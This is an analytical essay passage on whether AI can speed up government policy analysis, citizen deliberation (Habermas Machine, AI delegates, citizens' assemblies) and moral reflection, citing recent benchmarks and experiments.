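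Options without precedent are even harder to forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by the end of the year. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved in November. A single surprise at 5% is weak evidence of bias, and some experts deny that forecasters have any special problem with AI. But if forecasters do consistently underestimate AI progress, they are also likely to underestimate how fast new options will arrive.

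Decision-makers also need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen under each option. A mayor considering a scooter ban, for example, needs to know how many injuries to expect with the ban and how many without it. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told him that the systems had improved but probably still trailed the best superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are also difficult to score because only one of the outcomes can be observed. After Paris banned scooters, nobody could count the accidents that would have happened without the ban.

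Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Cities with many accidents may be more likely to ban scooters, so a forecaster could rightly expect more accidents in cities with bans even if the bans prevent injuries. The mayor needs to know what the ban itself would cause. One remedy is to forecast accidents for every combination of relevant background conditions, then compare cases that differ only in the ban. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team to forecast, but an AI system could do it easily. According to Alexander, at least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

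The Institute is trying to measure this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which is impossible with a real city. The real world is much harder to predict than the game, but the experiment may still show how much less accurate an AI system is on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones.

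Some forecasts can also influence the outcome. Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. His movement is campaigning for this treaty, and if its supporters had given up because of those numbers, the forecasts would have made the treaty less likely.

No forecast can settle a dispute over values, such as the one about the scooters. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay otherwise hopeful about AI in government, acknowledges that many political problems come from conflicts of values "that no amount of intelligence can undo".

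### Judging proposals

Comparing alternatives often means ranking proposals that nobody has tried yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI can do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 prompts, each describing a problem. Ten experienced researchers scored the proposals, four to each prompt. They scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, strongly confident after the discussion, had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale.

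They then asked AI models which proposal in each pair the researcher had preferred. The best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. Because there were only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 was the only model to do better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. On this test, at least, judgment has not improved along with general ability.

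Some of the causes look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured whichever proposal better answered the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on that. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time, a little below the human figure.

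Human judgment was also less reliable than the 77% suggests. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of the other pair only 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, they matched 68% of the time when researchers were strongly confident, but 49% of the time across all judgments. Discussion seems to have helped people see which questions they could answer, but not to agree on the rest. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

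The human judging was slow. For every five prompts, each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring and 60 minutes in discussion. This came to 90 hours in total, or 40 minutes per proposal. Only 50 of the 135 proposals were in a pair with a clear winner.

AI systems can write proposals far faster than that. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents write more than 90,000 proposals from the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared them with papers that human scientists published in 2026. The agents often picked the same problems as the scientists, but much less often the same concrete approaches. Scientists' choices are an imperfect standard, since a whole field can overlook a good idea. But having people judge the proposals at 40 minutes each would take 60,000 hours, about thirty years of full-time work for one person.

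*SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models can screen out weak research proposals, using proposals of known quality. With a standard prompt, the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B caught only 5.4% of the weak proposals. With a more aggressive prompt it caught 55.6%, but it also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. This model is old by now, but the result shows how much a verdict can depend on the wording of the prompt. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that AI judges can reproduce people's average scores without reliably telling stronger proposals from weaker ones.

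### Everyday analysis

Most analysts in a ministry or city hall spend their days gathering evidence, working with data and drafting, rather than ranking proposals. The best measurements of how much time AI saves on such work come from neighbouring fields. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 as an assistant. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI. It does show that a better assistant can reduce the human hours a task takes, but the quality of a briefing is harder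 to measure than a program's running time.

The closest comparison for quality comes from Epoch AI, whose staff write analyses for the public. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its index of general ability. Staff would still have to correct or redo the work, which would offset part of the time saved.

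An experiment on shareholder votes, in which investors decide on proposals put to a company, is closer to political advice. According to *Building Political Superintelligence*, AI recommendations matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes to a proposal's wording could easily reverse the AI's advice. Interested parties write most of the proposals that governments consider, and they would soon learn which wordings work. Officials could have the AI judge several rewordings of each proposal, but they would have to judge for themselves any proposal on which its advice changed.

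### Which stages speed up

AI can do the searching, reading and short-term forecasting thousands of times faster than a human team, at about the same accuracy. People still have to decide exactly what to ask. Alexander's question about colds, for example, could have meant the total number of colds or the number of people who catch one, and the choice depends on what the philanthropists care about. The speed-up is much smaller so far for predicting the effects of a decision and for ranking untried proposals, because people cannot yet rely on the answers without redoing much of the work.

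The 100-day deliberation described earlier included 80 days of research and analysis. Suppose that 60 of those days went to gathering evidence and forecasting, which AI cuts to almost nothing, and the other 20 to comparing untried alternatives, which AI only halves. The whole process would then take about 30 days, making it 3.3 times faster, compared with 4.8 times if AI sped up all the analysis a hundredfold. People would spend 20 of those 30 days reading, talking and voting.

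## How much can AI speed up public deliberation?

In the 100-day example, faster analysis doesn't shorten the 20 days that require people's own time. An AI mediator, which gathers people's stated views and drafts statements they might agree on, could shorten the discussion. An AI delegate, which takes part in a discussion on behalf of a person or group, could remove most of the 20 days, because the people it represents would hardly need to be there. Researchers have tried both with real participants.

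### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies face a trilemma. They want political equality (every voice counts the same), mass participation, and good deliberation (people think an issue through before deciding). A process that achieves two of these aims usually falls short on the third.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) compares the strengths and weaknesses of familiar processes. A mass vote, like the one on Paris scooters, includes everyone equally but doesn't require anyone to think. Online forums let many people argue, but organised interests can dominate them. A citizens' assembly gives its members an equal say and time to think but leaves almost everyone out. Most assemblies have between 50 and 200 members, according to *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which argues for using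 AI to help far larger groups deliberate.

A snap vote or a smaller panel would always be quicker, so a speed-up from AI counts only if it doesn't set back any of Fishkin's three aims.

### How long it takes now

Reforming the US kidney transplant system took 20 years, according to Tessler and colleagues. In the early 2000s, the system allocated kidneys according to patients' time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics argued that this was unfair to older people, gave too little weight to medical urgency and might treat some demographic groups worse than others. Everyone affected could take part in the consultations, and after many rounds of feedback the authorities adopted a formula that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups praised it, but patients had meanwhile waited under rules that many people thought unfair.

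Snohomish County, in Washington State, took less than a year to produce recommendations on how its government should use AI. In August 2025, journalists reported that local officials in the state were using ChatGPT to answer emails, write speeches and draft policy. In response, the county council backed a citizens' assembly. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the organisers posted 15,000 invitations and that the council promised in advance to respond to the proposals.

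New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes 40 residents who met over three weekends, put in a total of more than 1,000 hours and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by a reporter who spoke to the group, puts the number of residents at 29. In the National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*, the organisers estimate the work at roughly 40 hours. At 40 hours each, 29 people would have supplied about 1,160 hours and 40 people about 1,600.

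The members spent much of the first weekend listening to experts and finding out which AI tools the county already had, including licence-plate cameras and software that prompts emergency call handlers. Some wondered why they were there if officials had already adopted the tools. On the second weekend, they acted out scenes such as a heart-attack call to an AI phone system that doesn't treat it as urgent. They then pinned up proposals for one another to criticise. One group wanted the county to drop any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred 5%. On the last day, they voted for several hours. Recommendations needed 80% support to pass, and a proposal that AI should not replace whole departments failed with 79%.

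AI could have helped with some of this, for example by grouping similar proposals or drafting compromises on the error rate. It is harder to see how AI could have sped up one member's change of mind. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI altogether, but came to accept its use for services such as translation after hearing how other people used it.

The assembly also met on only six of the roughly 315 days between the press report and the presentation of the recommendations on 8 July 2026. If AI had eliminated those six days, the county would have saved less than 2% of the time. The rest went on deciding to hold an assembly, organising it, recruiting members and waiting between weekends.

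### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes the system and its tests.

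A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person has five minutes to write a private paragraph giving their opinion and reasons. A language model reads the paragraphs and drafts perhaps 32 candidate statements that combine the opinions in different ways.

Another model then predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging by what that member wrote. The system treats these predicted rankings as ballots and holds a simulated election. It uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. If more members prefer statement A to statement B than the reverse, A beats B, and a statement that beats all the others wins. (The method has a further rule for cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.)

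Counting only first choices could let a minority's favourite win, because many candidates are near-copies of one another. Suppose three of the five members favour a compromise but split their first choices among three versions of it, while the other two agree on a rival statement. The rival would win with two votes, even though each version of the compromise would beat it three to two in a pairwise comparison.

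The members then rank several of the leading statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner. Each member writes a private critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques to draft new candidates, runs another simulated election and gives the members revised statements to rank. Finally, the members choose between the original winner and the revised one. They never talk to one another directly.

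The researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, and found that the simulated election mattered most for how strongly people endorsed the statements. A general-purpose chatbot that only summarises a discussion lacks this step.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. The mediators received training, and they earned a bonus each time their group preferred their statement to the AI's. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

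The AI did modestly better than amateur mediators. Experienced mediators, who would normally talk to the group, might have done better. The AI's statements averaged 126 words against the amateurs' 105, and people tended to rate longer statements more highly, but they still endorsed the AI's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer, but no better at including the minority's view.

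The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group of five split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, roughly what would happen if one person switched to the majority in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

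In 75 further groups, members read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their agreement did not change. Groups did converge similarly when they had preferred a human mediator's statement to the AI's, so mediation in general, rather than AI, may have caused the convergence.

More surprisingly, the revised group statements gave minority views more weight than the first drafts did. The researchers converted each opinion and each group statement into numbers that represent its position between agreeing and disagreeing, then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority side. Minorities averaged 29% of their groups, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. Minority members presumably had more to object to in the first draft, and the revision incorporated their objections. People still moved towards the majority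 more often than towards the minority, and an AI system that writes the statement of common ground may also influence which views people settle on.

In April and May 2023, a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to match the UK population met for three one-hour sessions and covered nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

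The virtual assembly covered nine questions in three hours, while Snohomish spent 40 hours on one subject. But the virtual assembly skipped expert testimony and fact-finding, which took up much of Snohomish's first weekend, and its members produced general statements rather than recommendations a council could adopt. A critic in Communications of the ACM also objects that the researchers did not measure whether participants came to understand or respect one another. If participants did not, the system might only have found wording everyone could accept while the underlying dispute remained.

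Participants' trust in the mediator may also have been misplaced. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a reply by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suspect that people saw the system as objective because they misunderstood design choices such as the voting rule. Whoever chooses that rule can give minorities more weight or less.

### How much time a mediator saves

The Habermas Machine drafted statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. Each question still took participants about 15 minutes, because they had to write, read, rank and criticise.

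Suppose a human mediator takes five minutes per draft and each question needs two drafts. The whole discussion then lasts 25 minutes, of which participants supply 15, so the human share h is 0.6. If the AI cuts the ten minutes of drafting to ten seconds, k is 60 and

S = 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/60) ≈ 1.65.

Even if the mediator took no time, S would rise only to 1.67. If all 20 human days in the 100-day example went 1.65 times as fast, they would shrink to about 12. The whole deliberation would then take 22 days, making it 4.5 times as fast as without AI. This estimate is generous, because the mediator doesn't help people read their briefings.

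AI offers a larger gain in group size. A human can mediate among five people but cannot properly consider a thousand written opinions in an evening. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. An AI mediator would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Each tenfold increase in the number of people adds one level. If each level took 15 minutes, 1,000 people would need 45 minutes and ten million would need an hour and 45 minutes.

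The proposal would ease the trilemma a great deal if it worked, but it still needs testing. Tessler and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for endorsement may produce short, bland statements in large groups. It is also hard to check whether a statement reflects a thousand opinions, although the tables would help by letting people inspect the statement at each level. Minority views are at particular risk. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which AI-written summaries systematically under-represented minorities and changed with the order of the contributions. A dissenter's critique is a fifth of what the mediator reads in a group of five, but by the seventh level of a ten-million-person discussion, the point survives only if the statements at every earlier level kept it.

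### Delegates that speak for people

AI mediators leave h high because people still have to write, read and rank. Developers of AI delegates try to remove that time too.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI delegate. The delegate interviews its user and keeps a document of the user's views, which it reuses across deliberations. It checks the open deliberations at intervals the user sets, joins those it judges it has enough information for, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. Delegates can also propose statements for the whole group. Every delegate ranks the proposals, and the Schulze method picks the winner. When a new proposal arrives, the site places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the delegate next returns, so the result is always up to date and nobody has to take part at the same time.

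By May 2026, 159 delegates had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations, or about 15 opinions per delegate. Users were not present for most of the deliberations, and some may not have known about them.

Low and colleagues could not directly measure how well the delegates represented their users, so they measured how similar the opinions in a deliberation were to one another, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that delegates wrote unattended averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the specific topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unattended opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

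Delegates' opinions are probably so uniform because a delegate that has no information about its user's views on a topic gives the language model's default answer. Delegates that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider mix of models, gave equally uniform opinions, and longer documents about a user did not make a delegate's opinions more distinctive. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more unusual views. Still, people's real views should not usually begin with the same four words as those of 35 others.

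Users can edit or withdraw anything their delegate has written, and the site emails them each week about the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users whose delegates ran on the site, only eight had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Correcting a delegate's document changes only the delegate's future opinions, so a user who discovers a mistake has to search past deliberations for it, which takes longer the more the delegate has been used.

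The speed-up depends on how long people spend checking what their AI delegates write. Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to take part in a discussion but three to read and correct what a delegate wrote. Someone who checks everything can then take part in five times as many discussions in the same time. Without checking, they could take part in any number, but nobody would know whether the opinions were theirs. Whether approval by proxy still counts as people's judgment is a separate question.

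Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked people how well their delegates represented them. They recruited 746 Americans, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and party, and had each help divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety policy. Everyone tried three methods on different topics, in random order. In one, they argued directly with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In another, a delegate interviewed them and then argued with the agents for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

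On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single system, so delegates closed only about half the gap between the single system and direct participation. Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68% of the satisfaction gap, as measured by a longer questionnaire, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. People generally agreed that their delegate had represented them accurately and had not said things they wouldn't say, though one complained that the delegate was "steamrolled".

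The participants' own views also changed slightly less when they sent a delegate. Their preferred budgets moved by 13.9 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 when they took part themselves. A good interview and seeing the outcome may therefore prompt much of the reflection that a discussion does. But even in the direct version, each person was in a discussion with four machines, and some found it hard to keep up. Participants split evenly when asked to compare a delegate with a discussion among real people.

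Delegates could make participation less equal. In 5,947 simulated deliberations, Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions that AI-generated characters gave their delegates. The final budget was closer to a character's wishes when the delegate wrote longer messages, cooperated less, named exact figures or spoke later. Of the five models used, Claude Opus 5 gave delegates the most influence and Mistral Large the least. People who could afford a better delegate, or knew how to instruct one, would have more say. Of the human participants, 80% were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation. Limits on the length and number of messages might help, but nobody has yet tested how well.

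### Agreement that settles little

Early in their project, Anthis and colleagues had delegates draft open-ended policies on swarms of AI agents. The characters the delegates represented were easily satisfied, and all 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity because the delegates already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets because dividing a fixed sum brought out real disagreement.

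Low and colleagues found the same problem when they compared ten ways of turning delegates' opinions into a single statement. They asked two AI judges how well each statement represented the delegates and how usable it would be for a policymaker. Habermolt's own method scored best on representation, but the judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for usability. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 for usability but represented the delegates less well. The size of this trade-off is uncertain because the judges disagreed widely about how much less well it represented them, and there were only ten deliberations.

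The trade-off probably arises because people can all support a principle such as transparency, but a statement that names an agency, a deadline and a penalty gives some of them something to oppose. A discussion that reaches the principle in 15 minutes leaves the argument about the penalty for someone to have later. Snohomish's members spent some of their 40 hours arguing about whether the error limit should be 5% or 15%, which a quicker process could easily have left as "regular checks for accuracy".

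### AI in real consultations

Governments have mostly used AI to read what people send them. The state programme Engaged California began with a consultation on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Weinberg reports that the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse over 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. At three minutes each, one official could read 4,000 responses in five weeks, so Weinberg slightly overstates the difficulty in thinking that a city government could not have handled so many before. Sorting them by theme would take longer, and few cities would pay for it.

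Taiwan's vTaiwan uses Polis, an online tool in which people vote on one another's short statements. The software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that win support across the groups. Polis scales very well because a vote takes seconds, but people react to isolated statements instead of working through one another's reasons.

These examples show that officials can take in more contributions, but not that they can reach decisions sooner. Weinberg notes a common complaint about public consultations in general, that citizens make recommendations and never learn what became of them. He also describes how a government could put 50,000 responses through an AI system in 48 hours to meet a deadline and get a tidy report, but skip the careful rereading through which people come to understand one another.

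Controlled experiments provide better evidence about quality. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some people in divisive online political conversations an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase their messages. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, without changing their policy positions. In other work that Enríquez and colleagues review, people took less extreme positions after an AI system questioned them about their reasons, and rival partisans agreed more when they had accurate information about what others think.

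Enríquez and colleagues conclude that the components can work in carefully designed settings, but do not yet conclude that they work reliably in ordinary use. The benefits they review concern civility, participation and moderation more than time saved. They think AI should make information easier to obtain but cannot greatly speed up the central part of deliberation, which is understanding other people's perspectives and revising one's own beliefs. That process is inherently slow, they argue, and hurrying it would sacrifice the change of mind that makes deliberation worth having.

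AI may be able to shorten deliberation more than pessimistic estimates suggest, since participants in the Habermas Machine experiments moved closer together in 15 minutes per question. But they were discussing familiar subjects, such as the voting age and immigration, on which they had probably been forming opinions for years. The result may not hold for new options, which people haven't had years to think about.

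### How many assemblies could a country hold?

Even if each deliberation stays slow, a country can hold many at once, as in the Paris calculation. If 100 million adults each gave 25 hours a year to public questions, about half an hour a week, they would contribute 2.5 billion hours. At 1,000 hours per assembly, a little less than Snohomish used, that is enough for 2.5 million assemblies a year.

Each assembly would have 25 members serving for 40 hours, so an average adult would serve about once every 19 months. Paying members $500 each, as Snohomish did, would cost about $31 billion a year. With two facilitators per assembly, the country would need 100,000 full-time facilitators. AI mediators could replace some of them, and AI briefings could replace some of the experts, who would otherwise be in short supply long before citizens were.

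Few countries could get every adult to take part. Snohomish sent 15,000 letters to fill a few dozen places. But even if only one adult in a hundred served, the country could hold 25,000 assemblies a year. If it had a hundred major options to judge, it could hold 250 assemblies on each, or one large assembly on each with most of the hours left over, so citizens' time would not be the scarce resource for such options.

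### What more hours cannot buy

Options can interact, as scooters and bicycle lanes do, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of options. Ten options make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Most pairs won't interact, and AI could search for the ones that do, but people would still have to settle any conflicts it found. For example, Snohomish's assembly recommended a new board to oversee the county's use of AI, and a separate assembly on road safety might want the same money. Neither group could resolve that conflict alone, and bringing them together would take another round of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues' tables of ten would not help much, because they combine views on one question, not answers to different questions.

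Assemblies also have to persuade people who were not there. Members may change their minds because they have heard the evidence and met people who disagree with them, but their neighbours have done neither. One member, a software engineer, said that talking to the others had made him consider social effects of AI that he hadn't thought about before. A software engineer elsewhere in the county would see only the list of recommendations. Trust in the process can partly make up for this, because people often accept a decision they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. That trust is easier to establish for one well-publicised assembly a year than for hundreds that most people have never heard of. A mediator that handled millions of participants would leave fewer people out, but each person would have a much smaller part, and many people may value taking part for its own sake.

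The last constraint is the body that makes the decision binding. Snohomish's council agreed in advance to respond to the assembly, but its members still had to read 35 recommendations, consult lawyers and staff, find money and vote. If a council could handle two recommendations a week, 35 would take about four months, and the recommendations of ten such assemblies would take more than three years. Some of that work is analysis, which AI can speed up. Much of the rest depends on a fixed number of meetings and a few elected people, so a country with 25,000 assemblies and one legislature would move its backlog from the public to the legislature. Weinberg also argues that public bodies already lack the staff, procurement rules and legal frameworks to manage AI-assisted consultations responsibly.

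## Can AI speed up moral reflection?

Some new options call for moral reflection, which means thinking through what is valuable or right, including whether one's present values should change. A legislature with too many recommendations can hire more staff, but it is less clear what would make people reflect faster.

### When people agree on the facts

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, gives the example of medical experiments on pigs. Suppose everyone agrees that some experiments would lead to a treatment that saves 1,000 people a year, that they would cause 500 pigs severe pain before killing them, and that no other method would work. Forecasters would have nothing to add, but people would still disagree about whether to run the experiments. Some would go ahead because they put human lives first, and others would refuse because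 they think it wrong to hurt an animal for someone else's benefit.

Even one person may not know what her own values imply. Suppose she has always thought it wrong to experiment on small children, however many lives it might save. If her reason is that they can suffer and cannot consent, it also applies to pigs, but if her reason is that they are human, it doesn't. She has probably never had to choose between these reasons, because both led to the same conclusion in every case she has faced.

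New options often force such choices by separating things that used to go together. Philosophers deal with these choices by moving back and forth between judgments about cases and general principles, revising each until they fit. They call the result reflective equilibrium. The woman might keep her principle about suffering and turn against the pig experiments, or keep her view of the experiments and narrow the principle. Carlsmith suspects that ethics has no single correct way to do this. People may still want it done their own way, which they might not be able to describe.

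Parisians needed little reflection of this kind to decide about the scooters, because most already knew what they wanted from their streets. People need it when their existing values give no clear answer about an option, or give one they might come to regret.

### The case for speed

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that AI could do much of this thinking. His essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), starts from the fact that philosophy needs few experiments. For example, a philosopher can work on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose between boxes that someone has filled after predicting your choice, without a laboratory or a clinical trial. The physical delays that would slow AI research in medicine should therefore not apply.

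AI labour would also be abundant. If AI research effort grows as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, developers could put some of the added effort into philosophy, including work on better ways for AI to do philosophy. They might not, since science and software pay better.

The essay's remaining argument is an analogy with people. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but their general reasoning ability also gave them some philosophical insight. Philosophers have, for instance, largely abandoned logical positivism, the view that a statement means nothing unless logic or observation can test it. If people gained such insight as a by-product, AI systems that developers train to think clearly could gain more.

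One objection is that an AI system that has never felt pain may not understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models learn human intuitions from human writing, and that if consciousness turns out to be necessary, developers should build conscious AI to do the reflecting. The first reply is plausible for familiar cases, which people have written about at length, but less so for new ones. Building conscious AI would add a major moral question to the backlog, because people would also have to work out how to treat those systems.

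Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that AI could in principle find the right answers to important moral questions, and that even if it failed, it would probably come closer than people do. The essay uses this partly to argue for giving AI authority over major decisions, but AI that reasons well about ethics could equally serve as an adviser.

### The ladder

How could anyone train an AI system to be better at philosophy than its trainers? Bentham's Bulldog's first procedure depends on the idea that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Many readers can see that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last century, reasoned extremely well, though few could have written his books. The procedure works like a ladder:

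1. Human philosophers design tests and grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions.
2. Developers modify the systems to score better, until they are somewhat better than the philosophers who graded them.
3. These systems grade the next generation, which becomes better still.
4. Each generation grades the one after it, for as long as graders can recognise reasoning better than their own.

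Developers could also build several ladders separately. If the systems at the top agreed on a question, that would be some evidence that their answer was correct.

The ladder would save a lot of time if it worked, because people would do the grading on the lowest rung and the rest would run at machine speed. But people could check only the lowest rungs themselves.

The closest evidence on that first step is discouraging. AI safety research, like philosophy, has few checkable answers, and researchers in the *TASTE* experiment agreed about AI safety proposals only slightly more often than chance before they discussed them. The philosophers' grades might be more consistent, since they would be judging finished arguments instead of untried plans. If not, the first generation of AI would learn mostly from noise.

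Small errors also accumulate. If each generation has a 95% chance of correctly picking better reasoners for the next, the chance that 20 generations in a row get it right is about 36% (0.95 to the power of 20). A later generation might correct an earlier mistake, but it might also have inherited the flaw behind that mistake. According to Forethought's summary of a podcast with Adelstein, interviewer Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

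Graders may also reward what seems sensible to them. Bentham's Bulldog wants them to ignore conclusions, except when an answer is so wrong that the reasoning must have failed, such as a proof that the Earth is flat. Graders would struggle to apply this exception in ethics, because a correct but unfamiliar moral conclusion can look just as absurd. If they marked down everything strange, the ladder would produce polished versions of what people already believe.

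Even perfect grading might not lead to one answer. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal follower of Kant, who judges acts by the principles behind them, might be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than an ideal utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on welfare. The ladder would then produce better arguments for both sides of the pig dispute without settling it. Agreement between ladders would also be weak evidence if all the systems had learned from the same human writing.

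### Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, has proposed a procedure that doesn't depend on anyone grading philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks it arguably the most promising plan, describes it as follows:

1. Developers train several superintelligent systems, each with a different set of rules for reasoning, which the essay calls an epistemic constitution. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general principles.
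2. They test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting.
3. They pick the system that does best, or a mixture of the best few.
4. They put moral and other uncheckable questions to it and trust the answers.

The plan assumes that good reasoning is a general skill, so a way of weighing evidence that works wherever people can check it probably works elsewhere too.

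This seems right about some moral mistakes. People often give too little weight to the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers. A system with the same weakness would lose points on checkable questions about quantities, so the contest would tend to remove that weakness. The winner would then be less likely to treat harm to a million animals as if it were harm to a thousand.

However, the contest could not detect a difference in basic values. Two systems could reason identically, except that one gives a pig's pain the same weight as a person's and the other gives it none. They would make the same predictions about planets, proteins and elections and get the same score. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that reasoning may not lead to the right moral view without the right starting intuitions, and hopes that training for superintelligence would supply them. But a system could well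 become superhuman at physics without acquiring any particular view about how much a pig's pain matters.

The contest might even select the wrong method. Physicists favour theories that explain a great deal with few principles. A system that carried this preference into ethics might adopt a single rule, such as maximising pleasure, and dismiss every intuition that conflicts with it. That could be correct, or it could discard most of what people know about morality, and nobody could tell which from the system's scores in physics.

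Shulman's plan also starts late, because it needs superintelligent systems with a proven record in the sciences. By then, the same systems would probably be producing new options at full speed. Philosophers could start on the bottom rung of the ladder today.

### Why philosophy may fall behind

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, has long argued that technology could outrun philosophy. The central difficulty is that nobody can say exactly what counts as correct philosophical reasoning. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. Philosophy seems able to tackle almost any question, but it is extremely slow, and people have worked on some of its problems for thousands of years without settling them.

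Dai contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof ends the argument. Philosophers can always answer an argument with a counterargument, and the counterargument with a reply, and no fixed number of rounds is sure to settle the question. Dai compares this process to a theoretical computer that can revise its answer any number of times. The computer solves a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, but an observer cannot know whether the current answer is final. A society that consulted such a computer about an urgent option would not know when to act on its answer.

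Dai also explains why training an AI system on human philosophy might not be enough. In this simple model, a philosopher does three things:

- proposes ideas and arguments
- evaluates the ones already available
- changes as a result, so that she proposes and evaluates differently in future

Developers might teach a system to evaluate arguments, as the ladder does, and then have it search for whatever scores highest. But they would have few examples of really new ideas to train on, and they cannot observe the changes inside a philosopher's mind. Dai doesn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the new ideas and the mental changes would be safe, particularly over a long period.

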